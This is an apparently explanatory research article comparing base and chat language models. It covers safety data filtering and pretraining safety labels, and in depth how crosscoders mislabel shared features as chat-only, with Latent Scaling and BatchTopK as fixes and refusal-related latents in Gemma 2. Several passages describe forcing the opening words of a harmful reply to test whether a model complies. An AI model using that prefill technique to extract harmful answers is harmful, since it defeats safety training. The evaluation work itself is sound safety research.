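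Qwen2.5's developers used Qwen2's instruct models to score and filter pretraining data, and to write synthetic text, particularly on mathematics, code and general knowledge (*Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, 2024). The Qwen-2.5-7B base model that Yu and colleagues tested had therefore learned partly from the output of chat models. A chat model's essay on chemistry may contain no refusals but still carry over the model's caution and tone. Training on such text also makes it harder to separate pretraining from post-training, because one generation's post-training can affect the next generation's base model.

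### Removing unsafe text

Filtering the pretraining data is another intervention. According to Google's technical report on Gemma 2, the developers did this to reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances", partly to make harmful output less likely from the pretrained models as well as the fine-tuned ones.

Filtering could raise the refusal rate without adding any refusals. For example, in 100 passages where someone asks for dangerous help, the other person might refuse in 20, comply in 60, and change the subject in 20. If a filter removes 50 of the passages with compliance, refusals rise from 20% of the passages to 40%. A real filter might also remove some refusals, since they mention the same dangerous subjects, which would make the effect smaller.

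Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence on this question in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. They trained one set only on safe text. For the others, they added safety interventions from the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. These included harmful web pages rewritten with explanations of the danger, and dialogues in which a harmful request receives a refusal. With ordinary sampling, the base models trained only on safe text were the least safe when continuing harmful prompts.

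This result counts against the idea that filtering is the best way to make a base model safe. Filtering may still have some effect, because the comparison didn't include a model trained on unfiltered text. The models trained only on safe text may have been safer than such a model, though less safe than the models whose training text included refusals. The test also measured harmful completions, not how often the models refused.

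A base model can also learn to give harmful answers from harmless text. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial medical world of invented drugs and effects. They removed the only text they treated as forbidden, which named a drug that would cause a given harm, but kept descriptions of side effects. After post-training, the model refused direct requests, but when the researchers supplied the opening of its reply, it correctly named a harmful drug in about 31% of cases. For example, it had learned that a particular drug causes heart failure, and could name that drug when asked for one that does. Removing every mention of harmful effects nearly eliminated such answers, but also lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%. Similarly, filtering explicit harmful instructions out of ordinary web text may leave much of the knowledge needed to write them.

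### Safety training before the "base" checkpoint

Developers can also build safety behaviour directly into pretraining, as Sam and colleagues did with their refusal dialogues. Their models learned these by ordinary next-token prediction. The interventions changed the models' activations as well as their output, and the earlier they began, the better a linear probe could separate safe from unsafe text in the last layer. The effect was slight with the rewritten pages and refusals alone, and larger when the team also inserted a special token marking unsafe text. So the developer's choices partly determine how clearly a base model distinguishes harmful from harmless text, which affects any refusal direction computed from the model.

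Li and colleagues taught base models to judge the safety of text as they write it. They split 100 billion tokens of educational web text into passages of up to about 100 words and labelled each one with a small classifier. After each passage they inserted its label, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category, and after unsafe passages they also inserted the end-of-document token. A 1.7-billion-parameter model could thus learn during pretraining to recognise unsafe text and stop writing.

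The team then gave base models the beginnings of harmful texts to complete. The standard base model produced harmful completions in 9.89% of cases, the one trained with safety labels in 2.92%, and a version that added short hints about how the passages connect in 1.01%. These rates differ from refusal rates because a model that writes "Unsafe" and stops gives no harmful answer, but a scorer looking for "I'm sorry" would not count that as a refusal.

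Whether this behaviour survives depends on post-training. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models with and without the labels, then forced the opening words of a harmful answer and measured how often the model went on to comply:

| Safety labels in | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64% |
| Pretraining only | 65% |
| Post-training only | 18% |
| Both stages | 7% |

With ordinary post-training, the labels in pretraining made no difference in this test, which the team attributes to the very different data in the two stages. Forcing the opening of an answer is a harder test than the one they gave the base models, so the stopping behavior may have survived in easier cases. When post-training also used the labels, including them in pretraining reduced harmful compliance from 18% to 7%. In that case, part of the chat model's safety came from training its developers completed before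 the checkpoint they call "base".

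## How can a crosscoder label a shared feature as chat-only?

The studies of refusal and personas mostly began with a concept the researchers had chosen, such as harm or evil. Researchers using a crosscoder instead train one dictionary on both models and sort its latents into those both models use and those only one uses. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method as a way to find what fine-tuning had changed.

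The original training objective can put a latent in the chat-only group even though the base model's activations contain the same concept. So finding a latent for refusing requests in that group would not show that post-training created it. In *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*, an earlier version of their paper on sparsity artifacts, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that most of the chat-only latents of Gemma 2 2B failed a check for this problem.

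### One activation strength, two decoders

To train a crosscoder, researchers run the base model and the chat model on the same text and record both residual streams at the same layer. Neither model writes anything, so the method compares how the two represent a text and not how they would answer it. Every token yields a pair of vectors, which an encoder combines into one activation strength for each latent j:

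$$z_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j\right)$$

The vectors e and the number b are learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each latent also has two decoder directions, one per model, from which the crosscoder rebuilds the two original vectors:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + c^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + c^{\text{chat}}$$

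Here c is a constant vector for each model. If a latent has activation strength 2 on some token and its decoders are (1, 0) for the base model and (0, 1.5) for the chat model, it adds (2, 0) to the base reconstruction and (0, 3) to the chat reconstruction. In principle, a single latent can therefore represent a concept whose direction rotated during post-training. But because both models share the same activation strength, one latent can't represent a concept that is active in both models on some tokens and only in the chat model on others.

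Training minimises

$$L = \|h^{\text{base}}-\hat h^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{chat}}-\hat h^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j z_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

averaged over many tokens. As in a standard SAE, the loss combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty, known as the L1 penalty, whose weight is λ.

The penalty includes the decoder norms (lengths) because, without them, training could reduce the penalty by making every activation smaller and every decoder vector longer, without changing the reconstruction. As Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) explain in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, ordinary SAEs avoid this problem by fixing every decoder vector to length one. That wouldn't work in a crosscoder, because researchers want to measure the difference between the two decoder lengths.

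### From decoder norms to labels

If only the chat model represents a concept, any nonzero base decoder would worsen the base reconstruction and increase the penalty, so training should shrink that decoder to zero. Lindsey and colleagues tested this with a crosscoder of one million latents, trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups by relative decoder norm. Most were shared, and each model had between four and five thousand of its own. They couldn't readily interpret most of the model-specific latents, and presented the results as preliminary.

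Minder and colleagues express the comparison as a relative norm difference:

$$\Delta = \frac12\left(\frac{\|d^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d^{\text{base}}\|)} + 1\right)$$

Δ is 0.5 when the two decoders have equal length and 1 when the base decoder has length zero. The team calls a latent chat-only if Δ is between 0.9 and 1, base-only if it is between 0 and 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. The remaining latents get no label.

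These cut-offs are less strict than you would expect from the names. When the chat decoder is longer, Δ equals 1 − r/2, where r is the base decoder's length divided by the chat decoder's. A latent therefore counts as chat-only if its base decoder is at most a fifth the length of its chat decoder.

Other teams use different cut-offs and scales. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, treat a latent as exclusive to one model only if it scores above 0.95 or below 0.05. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) divides each decoder's norm by the sum of the two norms. If the chat decoder's norm is 1 and the base decoder's is 0.2, the chat decoder's share is 0.83, so a latent that just meets the 0.9 cut-off on Minder and colleagues' scale would miss the same cut-off on this scale.

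None of these measures takes direction into account. In Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder, the two decoders of a shared latent nearly always pointed the same way, but for a few thousand latents the correlation was very low or negative. These latents still count as shared by decoder norm, though the team suspects that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

If the base model lacks a concept, that concept's latent should have a base decoder of length zero. Researchers who label a latent chat-only are inferring the converse, that a short base decoder means the base model lacks the concept. Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty makes this inference fail, which they call Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling.

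### Complete Shrinkage

Consider a concept that has strength 1 in the chat model's activations and 0.2 in the base model's, along the same direction. One latent represents it, with its activation fixed at 1, and the penalty weight λ is 0.5. Fixing the activation changes nothing important, since only the product of activation and decoder length affects the loss. If the concept has strength s in a model and the decoder has length n, that model's part of the loss is

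$$(s-n)^2 + 0.5\,n$$

The slope of this expression is zero at n = s − 0.25. For the chat model, the best length is therefore 0.75. For the base model the formula gives −0.05, but a length can't be negative, so the best available value is 0:

| Base decoder length | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (exact reconstruction) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

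With norms of 0.75 and 0, Δ is exactly 1. The latent looks the same as one for a concept that the base model doesn't have, even though the base model represents this concept at a fifth of the chat model's strength.

The penalty subtracts the same amount, λ/2, from the latent's contribution to each model. This shrinks the strong contribution by a quarter and removes the weak one entirely. Complete Shrinkage therefore affects concepts that post-training greatly strengthened. If post-training mainly amplifies what a base model already represents, as several of the persona results suggest, the concepts it amplifies are the most likely to look chat-only.

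A penalty weight of 0.5 makes the arithmetic easy, but it isn't realistic for every version of the loss. Minder and colleagues use half the length of each error vector instead of the squared length, with a penalty weight of about 0.04. By the same calculation, training with their loss removes a base decoder when the concept's strength is below roughly 8% of the length of the base model's remaining error. Shrinkage would then affect only fairly weak contributions, although a dictionary of tens of thousands of latents may have many of them.

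The effect comes from adding the two norms. However short the base decoder already is, shortening it further always reduces the penalty at the same rate. One could instead treat the two decoders as a single long vector and penalise its length:

$$\lambda z\sqrt{\|d^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|d^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$$

In this version, shortening the base decoder reduces the penalty less and less as the decoder approaches zero. In the worked case, the best lengths would be about 0.75 for the chat decoder and 0.15 for the base decoder. Both shrink by the same proportion, so the base decoder stays a fifth as long as the chat decoder.

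Lindsey and colleagues say this alternative achieves a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents, and they recommend it when finding model-specific features isn't important. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that penalising the joint length produces no exclusive features. So the pressure towards zero is deliberate. It removes small leftover values from the decoders of truly exclusive latents, but it also removes weak contributions that are real.

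### Latent Decoupling

Complete Shrinkage leaves part of the base model's activations unexplained. In Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in both models, with different latents for each.

Minder and colleagues illustrate this with a latent that has activation α and a decoder for each model. One can replace it with two latents that have the same activation. One copy keeps the base decoder and has a chat decoder of zero, and the other keeps the chat decoder and has a base decoder of zero. Both reconstructions stay the same, and so does the penalty:

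$$\lambda\alpha\left(\|d^{\text{base}}\| + \|d^{\text{chat}}\|\right) = \lambda\alpha\left(\|d^{\text{base}}\| + 0\right) + \lambda\alpha\left(0 + \|d^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

With α = 1, λ = 0.5 and both decoders of length 1, the penalty is 1 for the shared latent and 0.5 for each copy. The totals are equal, so the loss doesn't favor the shared latent, even though the copies use two active latents instead of one. A researcher who looked only at norms would find one base-only latent and one chat-only latent for a concept that is identical in the two models. If the penalty were on the joint length, it would be about 0.71 for the shared latent and still 1 for the two copies together, so the tie is another consequence of adding the norms.

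In this simplest case the dictionary's limited size counts against the copies, because they take up two entries instead of one. This changes when the models use the concept in partly different places. Imagine a "danger" concept that is active in both models on 60 tokens, mostly in news reports. The chat model alone also activates it on 20 tokens at the start of a reply, and the base model alone on 20 tokens in crime fiction. The clearest description would use three latents: a shared one for the 60 tokens and an exclusive one for each group of 20. But two latents can do the same work, if a chat-only latent covers all 80 tokens on which the chat model represents danger, and a base-only latent covers the base model's 80. With decoders of length 1, the two arrangements compare as follows:

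| Arrangement | Dictionary entries | L1 penalty | Active latents, summed over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, chat-only and base-only | 3 | 160λ | 100 |
| Chat-only and base-only | 2 | 160λ | 160 |

The penalties are equal, but the two-latent arrangement frees a dictionary entry to represent something else. A free entry is valuable because, according to Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, even Anthropic's largest dictionaries are far too small to represent everything in the models they study.

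The base model already represents danger on 60 of the 80 tokens where the resulting chat-only latent is active, and post-training only changed where else the concept is active. The latent would nevertheless suggest that post-training had taught the model a concept of danger. Decoupling, which makes an existing concept look new, is thus most likely when post-training gives that concept a new use.

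Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reached a similar idea after finding that both models in their comparisons had almost the same number of exclusive latents, and that the ones they could interpret were active in similar contexts. In one of their examples, the base model might have a latent for the Assistant refusing a request, while the fine-tuned model has a similar latent that also carries information from the user's prompt.

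They built what they call a crude mock-up, generating artificial activations for two models from a common pool of concepts and varying how often each concept was active in both models at once. Concepts that were rarely active together came out as latents exclusive to one model, in similar numbers for each model. Every concept was available to both models, so the exclusive latents reflected differences in use. The simulation doesn't show how often this happens in real models.

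### Measuring how much of a latent the base model has

Decoder norms alone can't reveal either fault, because the loss that trains the decoders also causes the faults. Minder and colleagues' check, Latent Scaling, starts from a finished crosscoder. It takes a latent's activations and chat decoder as given, and finds the multiple β that best fits a set of target vectors y, one for each token i:

$$\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|\beta\, z_i\, d^{\text{chat}} - y_i\right\|^2$$

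No penalty applies here, so nothing pulls β towards zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution directly:

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i z_i\,(d^{\text{chat}}\cdot y_i)}{\|d^{\text{chat}}\|^2\,\sum_i z_i^2}$$

The team does this once with targets from the base model and once with targets from the chat model, and divides the first β by the second. Since the denominators are the same, they cancel:

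$$\nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}} = \frac{\sum_i z_i\,(d^{\text{chat}}\cdot y_i^{\text{base}})}{\sum_i z_i\,(d^{\text{chat}}\cdot y_i^{\text{chat}})}$$

The ratio ν compares how far the two models' targets extend along the latent's chat direction on tokens where the latent is active, weighting strong activations more heavily. It should be near 0 for a concept only the chat model has and near 1 for one both models have equally.

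The ratio can detect different things depending on the target. The overall ratio uses the models' activations. The error ratio uses what is left of the activations after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. It is high if the base model contains something that this latent could have explained but doesn't, which is the sign of Complete Shrinkage. The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstructions. It is high if other latents already supply the same content to the base reconstruction, as in Latent Decoupling.

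In the shrinkage example, the base model's activations have strength 0.2 along the concept's direction and the chat model's have strength 1, so the overall ratio is 0.2. The base decoder is zero, so the base reconstruction contains none of the concept and the reconstruction ratio is 0. There are no other latents to subtract, so the error ratio is also 0.2.

The error ratio would be very different if it used the ordinary reconstruction errors, which also subtract the latent's own contribution. The base model's error is 0.2 and the chat model's is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, which gives a ratio of 0.8. The concept is five times as strong in the chat model, but this ratio would make it look almost equally present in both. The 0.25 reflects only how much the penalty shortened the chat decoder. If the latent fitted the chat model perfectly, the chat error would be zero and the ratio would be undefined. Minder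 and colleagues avoid this by leaving the latent out of the reconstruction when they compute the error, so its whole contribution to the chat model stays in the target.

The danger example shows the opposite pattern. If the two copies reconstruct the concept completely, the base model has nothing left for the chat-only latent to account for, so the error ratio is 0. The base-only copy supplies the concept on 60 of the chat-only latent's 80 tokens, so the reconstruction ratio is 60/80.

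| Invented case, each labelled chat-only | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Overall ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept absent from the base model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete Shrinkage, base strength 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Latent Decoupling, 60 of 80 tokens | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

### Where to draw the line

Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The reconstruction limit is looser because even a truly chat-specific latent usually has a reconstruction ratio above zero. Other latents are active on the same tokens, and their decoders are rarely exactly orthogonal to its decoder, so they contribute a little along its direction.

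The decoupled latent clearly fails this standard. The shrunken one only just fails, because its error ratio is exactly 0.2. It would have passed at a base strength of 0.19, which is not meaningfully different from 0.20.

The shrunken latent is not quite chat-specific, but other thresholds classify it differently. In their later post, Dumas and colleagues count a latent as chat-only if its overall ratio is at most 0.3, which would include this one. When Minder and colleagues compare several pairs of models, they count a chat-only label as false if the ratio is above 0.6. The shrunken latent is far below that, so it would not be a false positive. All three classifications are compatible with the base model having the concept at a fifth of the strength. Reporting only how many features are "new" hides this variation, so publishing the ratios is more informative.

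Even an exact ratio leaves open what the base model does with the concept. Minder and colleagues consider a simple setting in which a latent is either on or off, and the concept is either absent from the target or present with strength α. Then

$$\beta = \alpha \cdot P(\text{concept present in target} \mid \text{latent active})$$

A ratio of 0.2 could mean that the base model always represents the concept at a fifth of the chat model's strength, or that it represents the concept at full strength on a fifth of the tokens. For refusal, the weak signal might never affect the output, while the full-strength but rare one might be a working mechanism that few prompts trigger. The L1 penalty treats both the same way, so in the worked case, a base model with the concept at full strength on one token in five would also end up with a base decoder of length zero.

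Latent Scaling also measures the concept only along the chat decoder's direction. Suppose both models represent a concept equally strongly, but along directions with a cosine similarity of 0.155, the similarity between the refusal directions of base and chat Olmo-3-7B. If the crosscoder splits the concept into two exclusive latents, the base model's activations extend only 0.155 times as far along the chat direction as the chat model's do. The chat latent would then pass both of Minder and colleagues' tests and count as chat-specific. A crosscoder can represent a rotated concept as one shared latent, but the L1 penalty doesn't reward this. Passing the tests is therefore good evidence that the base model doesn't use this direction in the same contexts, but weaker evidence that it lacks the concept.

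### Limiting the number of active latents

Both faults arise because the L1 penalty is an imperfect substitute for counting how many latents are active at once, which researchers want to keep low. The count changes in jumps, so it provides no gradient for training. The L1 penalty uses the total strength of the activations instead. Bussmann and colleagues note that this provides a gradient but also suppresses the activations and harms reconstruction.

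Their alternative, BatchTopK, limits the number of active latents directly. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n × k largest activations and sets the others to zero. With three tokens and k = 2, for example, it keeps six activations, and four might be on one token and one on each of the others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so a latent's activity on one token no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch.

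Minder and colleagues adapted this to crosscoders by ranking latents on their activation multiplied by the sum of their two decoder norms. The loss then consists of the two reconstruction errors and a small term that reactivates unused latents. Larger decoder norms make a latent more likely to be kept, so there is no longer pressure to shrink them.

Without the penalty, the best decoder lengths in the worked case are 1 and 0.2, which reproduce both models exactly. Δ is then 1 − 0.2/2 = 0.9, so the latent still barely counts as chat-only. A chat-only latent can therefore still be present in the base model under BatchTopK, but the decoder norms now reflect how strongly the base model has it. With a base strength of 0.24, the L1 crosscoder would still give a Δ of 1, while the BatchTopK crosscoder would give 0.88 and the latent would no longer count as chat-only.

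Limiting the count also discourages Latent Decoupling. For a concept that is identical in both models, the two copies take up two places on every token where the concept is active, while a shared latent takes up one. In the danger example, the two-latent arrangement uses 160 places and the three-latent arrangement uses 100, which frees 60 for other latents that can reduce the error elsewhere. A shared latent also ranks higher than either copy, because its score includes both decoders.

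The three-latent arrangement still needs an extra dictionary entry, and Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the dictionary's capacity will be a limiting factor. By their argument, decoupling should therefore become less common but not disappear. Both faults became rare in Gemma 2 2B with BatchTopK. Dumas and colleagues expect other methods that directly limit the number of active latents to work about as well, and *Delta-Crosscoder* adopts BatchTopK because of these two faults.

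BatchTopK has its own bias, towards shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, and a chat-only latent reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. BatchTopK selects the shared latent because its total reduction is 1.2, even though the chat-only latent matters more to the chat model. A similar bias exists under the L1 penalty when the dictionary is too small. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that a shared latent has twice the penalty of an exclusive one but also twice the benefit, and so twice the net benefit. They suggest that exclusive latents must be active more often to be included in the dictionary. They found that these latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to seemingly unrelated contexts.

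A crosscoder can therefore also miss features that post-training did add. To reduce this risk, Minder and colleagues tried selecting the top latents separately for each model, so that shared latents would lose their advantage. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of latents that passed both tests for being chat-specific did not increase.

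## How many chat-only features survive a check, and what are they?

To measure how common Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling are, Minder and colleagues trained one crosscoder with the L1 penalty and another with BatchTopK. They trained both on activations from layer 13, halfway through the network, as the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B processed web pages and chat logs. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active on each token, so neither could use more latents than the other to describe the same activations.

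Decoder norms gave two very different accounts of the same pair of models:

| Label by decoder norm | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

A researcher using only the L1 crosscoder would report that post-training added thousands of features and removed over a thousand, while one using BatchTopK would report about a hundred additions and almost no removals. BatchTopK's smaller counts don't come from a worse fit, since it explained 88% of the variance in the base model's activations and 87% in the chat model's, compared with 84% and 85% for the L1 crosscoder.

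### Counting the survivors

To pass both tests for being chat-specific, a chat-only latent needs an error ratio below 0.2 and a reconstruction ratio below 0.5. The team shows how many pass both only in a histogram, but the ranks it gives for individual latents allow us to estimate an upper limit. One L1 latent with an error ratio of 0.197 has the 404th-lowest ratio among the 3,176 chat-only latents. Slightly more than 400 can therefore pass the error test, so at most about 13% can pass both.

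For BatchTopK, the same kind of calculation gives a minimum of 125 passing latents out of 134. At least 131 have a reconstruction ratio of 0.43 or less, and at least 128 have an error ratio within 0.10 of zero. So at most three could fail on the reconstruction ratio and at most six on the error ratio, or nine in total if no latent fails both.

Under the team's looser standard, a label is false only if its ratio is above 0.6. By that standard, 2,132 of the L1 crosscoder's labels (67%) were false, compared with one of BatchTopK's.

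The BatchTopK label is reliable but misses many candidates. The team counted 301 latents in that crosscoder with ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 in the L1 crosscoder. Only 134 BatchTopK latents carry the label, so more than half of the 301 have base decoders too long to count as chat-only, even though the base model's activations contain little of what they represent. A researcher who wants a full list of candidates therefore needs to compute the ratios for every latent, not just those labeled chat-only.

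### Do these latents affect what the model writes?

A latent can be absent from the base model and still make no difference to the chat model's answers. To test for an effect, the team took the base model's activation at layer 13 and added what a set S of latents contributes to the chat model:

$$h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j\in S} z_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

They passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers and compared the predicted next token with the chat model's normal prediction. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

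$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

where p is the altered prediction, q the normal one, and t runs over all possible tokens. It is zero when the two predictions agree. Suppose the chat model would begin its reply with "I" 90% of the time and "To" 10% of the time, and that base activations change this to 50% each. The divergence is then about 0.51. If adding some latents brings the prediction to 80% and 20%, the divergence falls to about 0.04, and those latents have closed 91% of the gap.

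The team ran this test on 512 conversations with replies written by Gemma's chat model. The gap was more than three times as large over tokens 2 to 10 of the reply as over full replies, which agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. Using all the latents, which replaces the base reconstruction with the chat one, closed 59% of the gap over full replies and 78% over tokens 2 to 10. The two crosscoders did almost equally well, so they capture similar information and differ mainly in how they divide it among latents.

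The team tested whether decoder norms identify the latents that matter by ranking the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents by relative norm difference and comparing the top half with the bottom half. They did the same for the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest scores. In BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the nine tokens and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the two halves performed almost identically over full replies, and the bottom half did better over the nine tokens. When the team instead ranked the L1 latents by the error and reconstruction ratios, the top half was nearly as effective as BatchTopK's.

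The L1 norms rank some latents badly. For example, one L1 latent is active when the model has to reinterpret or clarify a request. Its error ratio is only 0.05, so the base model has almost none of it, yet it ranks near the bottom by norm, at 3,143rd of 3,176.

The 50% figure comes from the whole top half of the latents, not just the 134 chat-only ones. That half contains 1,588 latents, so over 1,400 of them aren't labeled chat-only. The test also leaves out part of the difference between the models. The layers after layer 13 come from the chat model in every condition, so any changes post-training made to them are present even when the researchers add nothing.

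The crosscoders also miss a good deal at layer 13 itself. Over full replies, restoring only the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than restoring the reconstruction did. Over the first nine tokens, it closed much less. The crosscoders thus capture how a reply starts better than how it continues, and their chat-specific latents are not a complete list of what changed.

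### What the survivors respond to

The team named latents by reading the texts that activate them and then testing each guess on new prompts. Several BatchTopK survivors are related to refusal, and they respond to different kinds of request:

| Latent responds to | "How to build a bomb?" | "Why are men so evil?" | Dislike of French people | "Should sex hurt?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | 76 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
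| Harmful content in general | 77 | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| Stereotypes | 0 | 54 | 48 | 0 |
| Sensitive subjects in general | 65 | 55 | 44 | 42 |

Each number is the highest activation on that prompt. A fifth latent activates after the model refuses. It activates even when the refused question is harmless, such as where Paris is, so it seems to track the refusal itself rather than the danger of the request.

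Steering the chat model gave some evidence that two of these latents influence refusals. The team asked how to make cheese and added one latent's direction at a time to the activations on the prompt. With the harmful-instructions latent, the model replied that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, and mentioned safety precautions. With the stereotypes latent, at five times its highest observed activation, the model warned against harmful stereotypes. In both cases it went on to discuss cheese-making. These are single examples in a chat model, but the different responses suggest that the latents represent different reasons for refusing.

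Many of the surviving features are unrelated to safety. One is active on questions about personal experiences and feelings, most strongly when the questions are about Gemma itself. Two others respond to false statements by the user. A feature for missing knowledge is active on "What is the current Gold price?" but not on "What determines the current Gold price?", which the model can answer without recent data. Another responds to a request for a detailed apple cake recipe but not for a one-sentence recipe. An assistant has to detect all these things before it replies, but representing them in this form may do little to help a model predict the text of ordinary web pages.

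As well as interpreting the latents itself, the team had Llama 3.3 70B write an explanation of each one and then use it to tell new texts that activate the latent from similar texts that don't. In the L1 crosscoder, the explanations worked much worse for the latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, they worked about equally well across the whole group. So a chat-only latent that nobody can interpret may be an artefact of training rather than a new feature.

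### The role of template tokens

Of BatchTopK's chat-only latents, 40% are active mainly on template tokens, and 67% have at least a third of their activations there. The latent that detects a completed refusal has 97% of its activations on template tokens, and the harmful-instructions latent has 27%.

To measure how much this matters, Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. The remaining divergence was 0.24 over full replies and 0.51 over the nine tokens, as good as or slightly better than the result of adding the half of the latents most specific to the chat model. Much of the difference between the two models at layer 13 is therefore at the few tokens that separate the turns.

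There are two possible explanations for this. The chat model may use the template tokens to collect conclusions about the request before it starts to write, such as that the request is dangerous or asks for a summary. Or the base model may have had little training on these tokens, so almost anything the chat model represents there looks new. The swap can't distinguish between these explanations because it replaces everything on those tokens at once.

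Kissane and colleagues had independently trained a crosscoder on the same two models without the chat template. Of its 16,384 latents, 265 (1.6%) were labelled chat-only, compared with 4.3% in the L1 crosscoder trained with the template. Minder and colleagues suggest that the missing template may partly explain the lower share, although the smaller dictionary may also have contributed.

### Refusal latents that a refusing base model lacks

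The harmful-instructions latent has an error ratio of about zero and a reconstruction ratio of 0.22, so the base version of Gemma 2 2B has very little of it. Base models can still refuse, as Kissane and colleagues found, because a latent related to refusal is only one part of what may produce a refusal.

Suppose that on a bomb-making request the chat model has an activation of 3 along a shared "danger" latent and 6 along a chat-specific one, while the base model has 3 and 0. The second latent passes every test for being chat-specific, but the base model can still refuse through the first, perhaps less often. In that case, post-training added to an ability to refuse that the base model already had.

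The prompt format may also hide a base model's refusals. The larger Gemma 2 9B base model needed a modified chat template to show them, but the crosscoder comparison of the two 2B models used the standard template. If the 2B base model also rarely refuses with that template, whatever it uses to refuse in other formats may not have been active during the comparison.

The level of detail also differs. Kissane and colleagues averaged over many harmful requests to get a single direction, while the crosscoder distinguishes stereotypes from requests for instructions. A base model could have a general response to danger without these finer distinctions.

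Minder and colleagues didn't measure how often the 2B base model refuses, and they didn't ablate any of these latents in it. Ablating them in a format where the base model does refuse would show whether its refusals use any of the same directions. If the refusals continued, the base and chat models would have at least partly different ways of refusing.

### Other models and other kinds of training

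The team repeated the comparison on two Llama 3 models and on two models that developers had fine-tuned for narrower purposes. "False" again means a ratio above 0.6:

| Model studied | L1 exclusive latents | False | BatchTopK exclusive latents | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 2 |
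| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

The L1 crosscoder was unreliable every time. BatchTopK did better, but about one in eight of its labels was false in the Llama models. The team also replaced several of Llama's special tokens with ordinary strings such as line breaks and hash signs, which provides a partial check on the role of template tokens. The 8B model still had 84 chat-only latents that were not false by the same standard, so such latents don't require the original special tokens.

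The last two rows don't compare a chat model with its base model. The medical model's reference checkpoint was Gemma's chat model. The other model, Nvidia's Nemotron, came from extended reinforcement learning on a model that could already write out long chains of reasoning. Nemotron's row shows zero false labels because BatchTopK found no exclusive latents to check. Reinforcement learning may have changed how the model uses its existing features, or its new features may have been too weak to appear in a dictionary that favours shared ones.

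*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) also calls the decoder-norm rule noisy and says that many features the rule flags as specific to one model are shared concepts. In the reasoning models it studies, the L1 crosscoder had the highest share of false labels.

### A new concept or an old one in a new place

Minder and colleagues say a significant limitation is that they can't distinguish concepts the chat model learned in post-training from existing ones that have shifted to different contexts. This is because Latent Scaling is computed for the base model only on tokens where the latent is active. In the earlier danger example, even a perfect crosscoder would have a separate chat-only latent for the 20 tokens at the start of replies. The base model doesn't represent danger on those tokens, so all three ratios are zero and the latent counts as chat-specific, even though the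 base model represents the same concept, along the same direction, on other text.

The L1 crosscoder contains likely examples of decoupling. The team found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose directions nearly matched, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were strongly active mainly in different contexts, and in some pairs they were almost never strongly active at the same time. Decoupling would produce pairs that are often active together, while pairs that are never active together look more like one concept that the two models use in different places.

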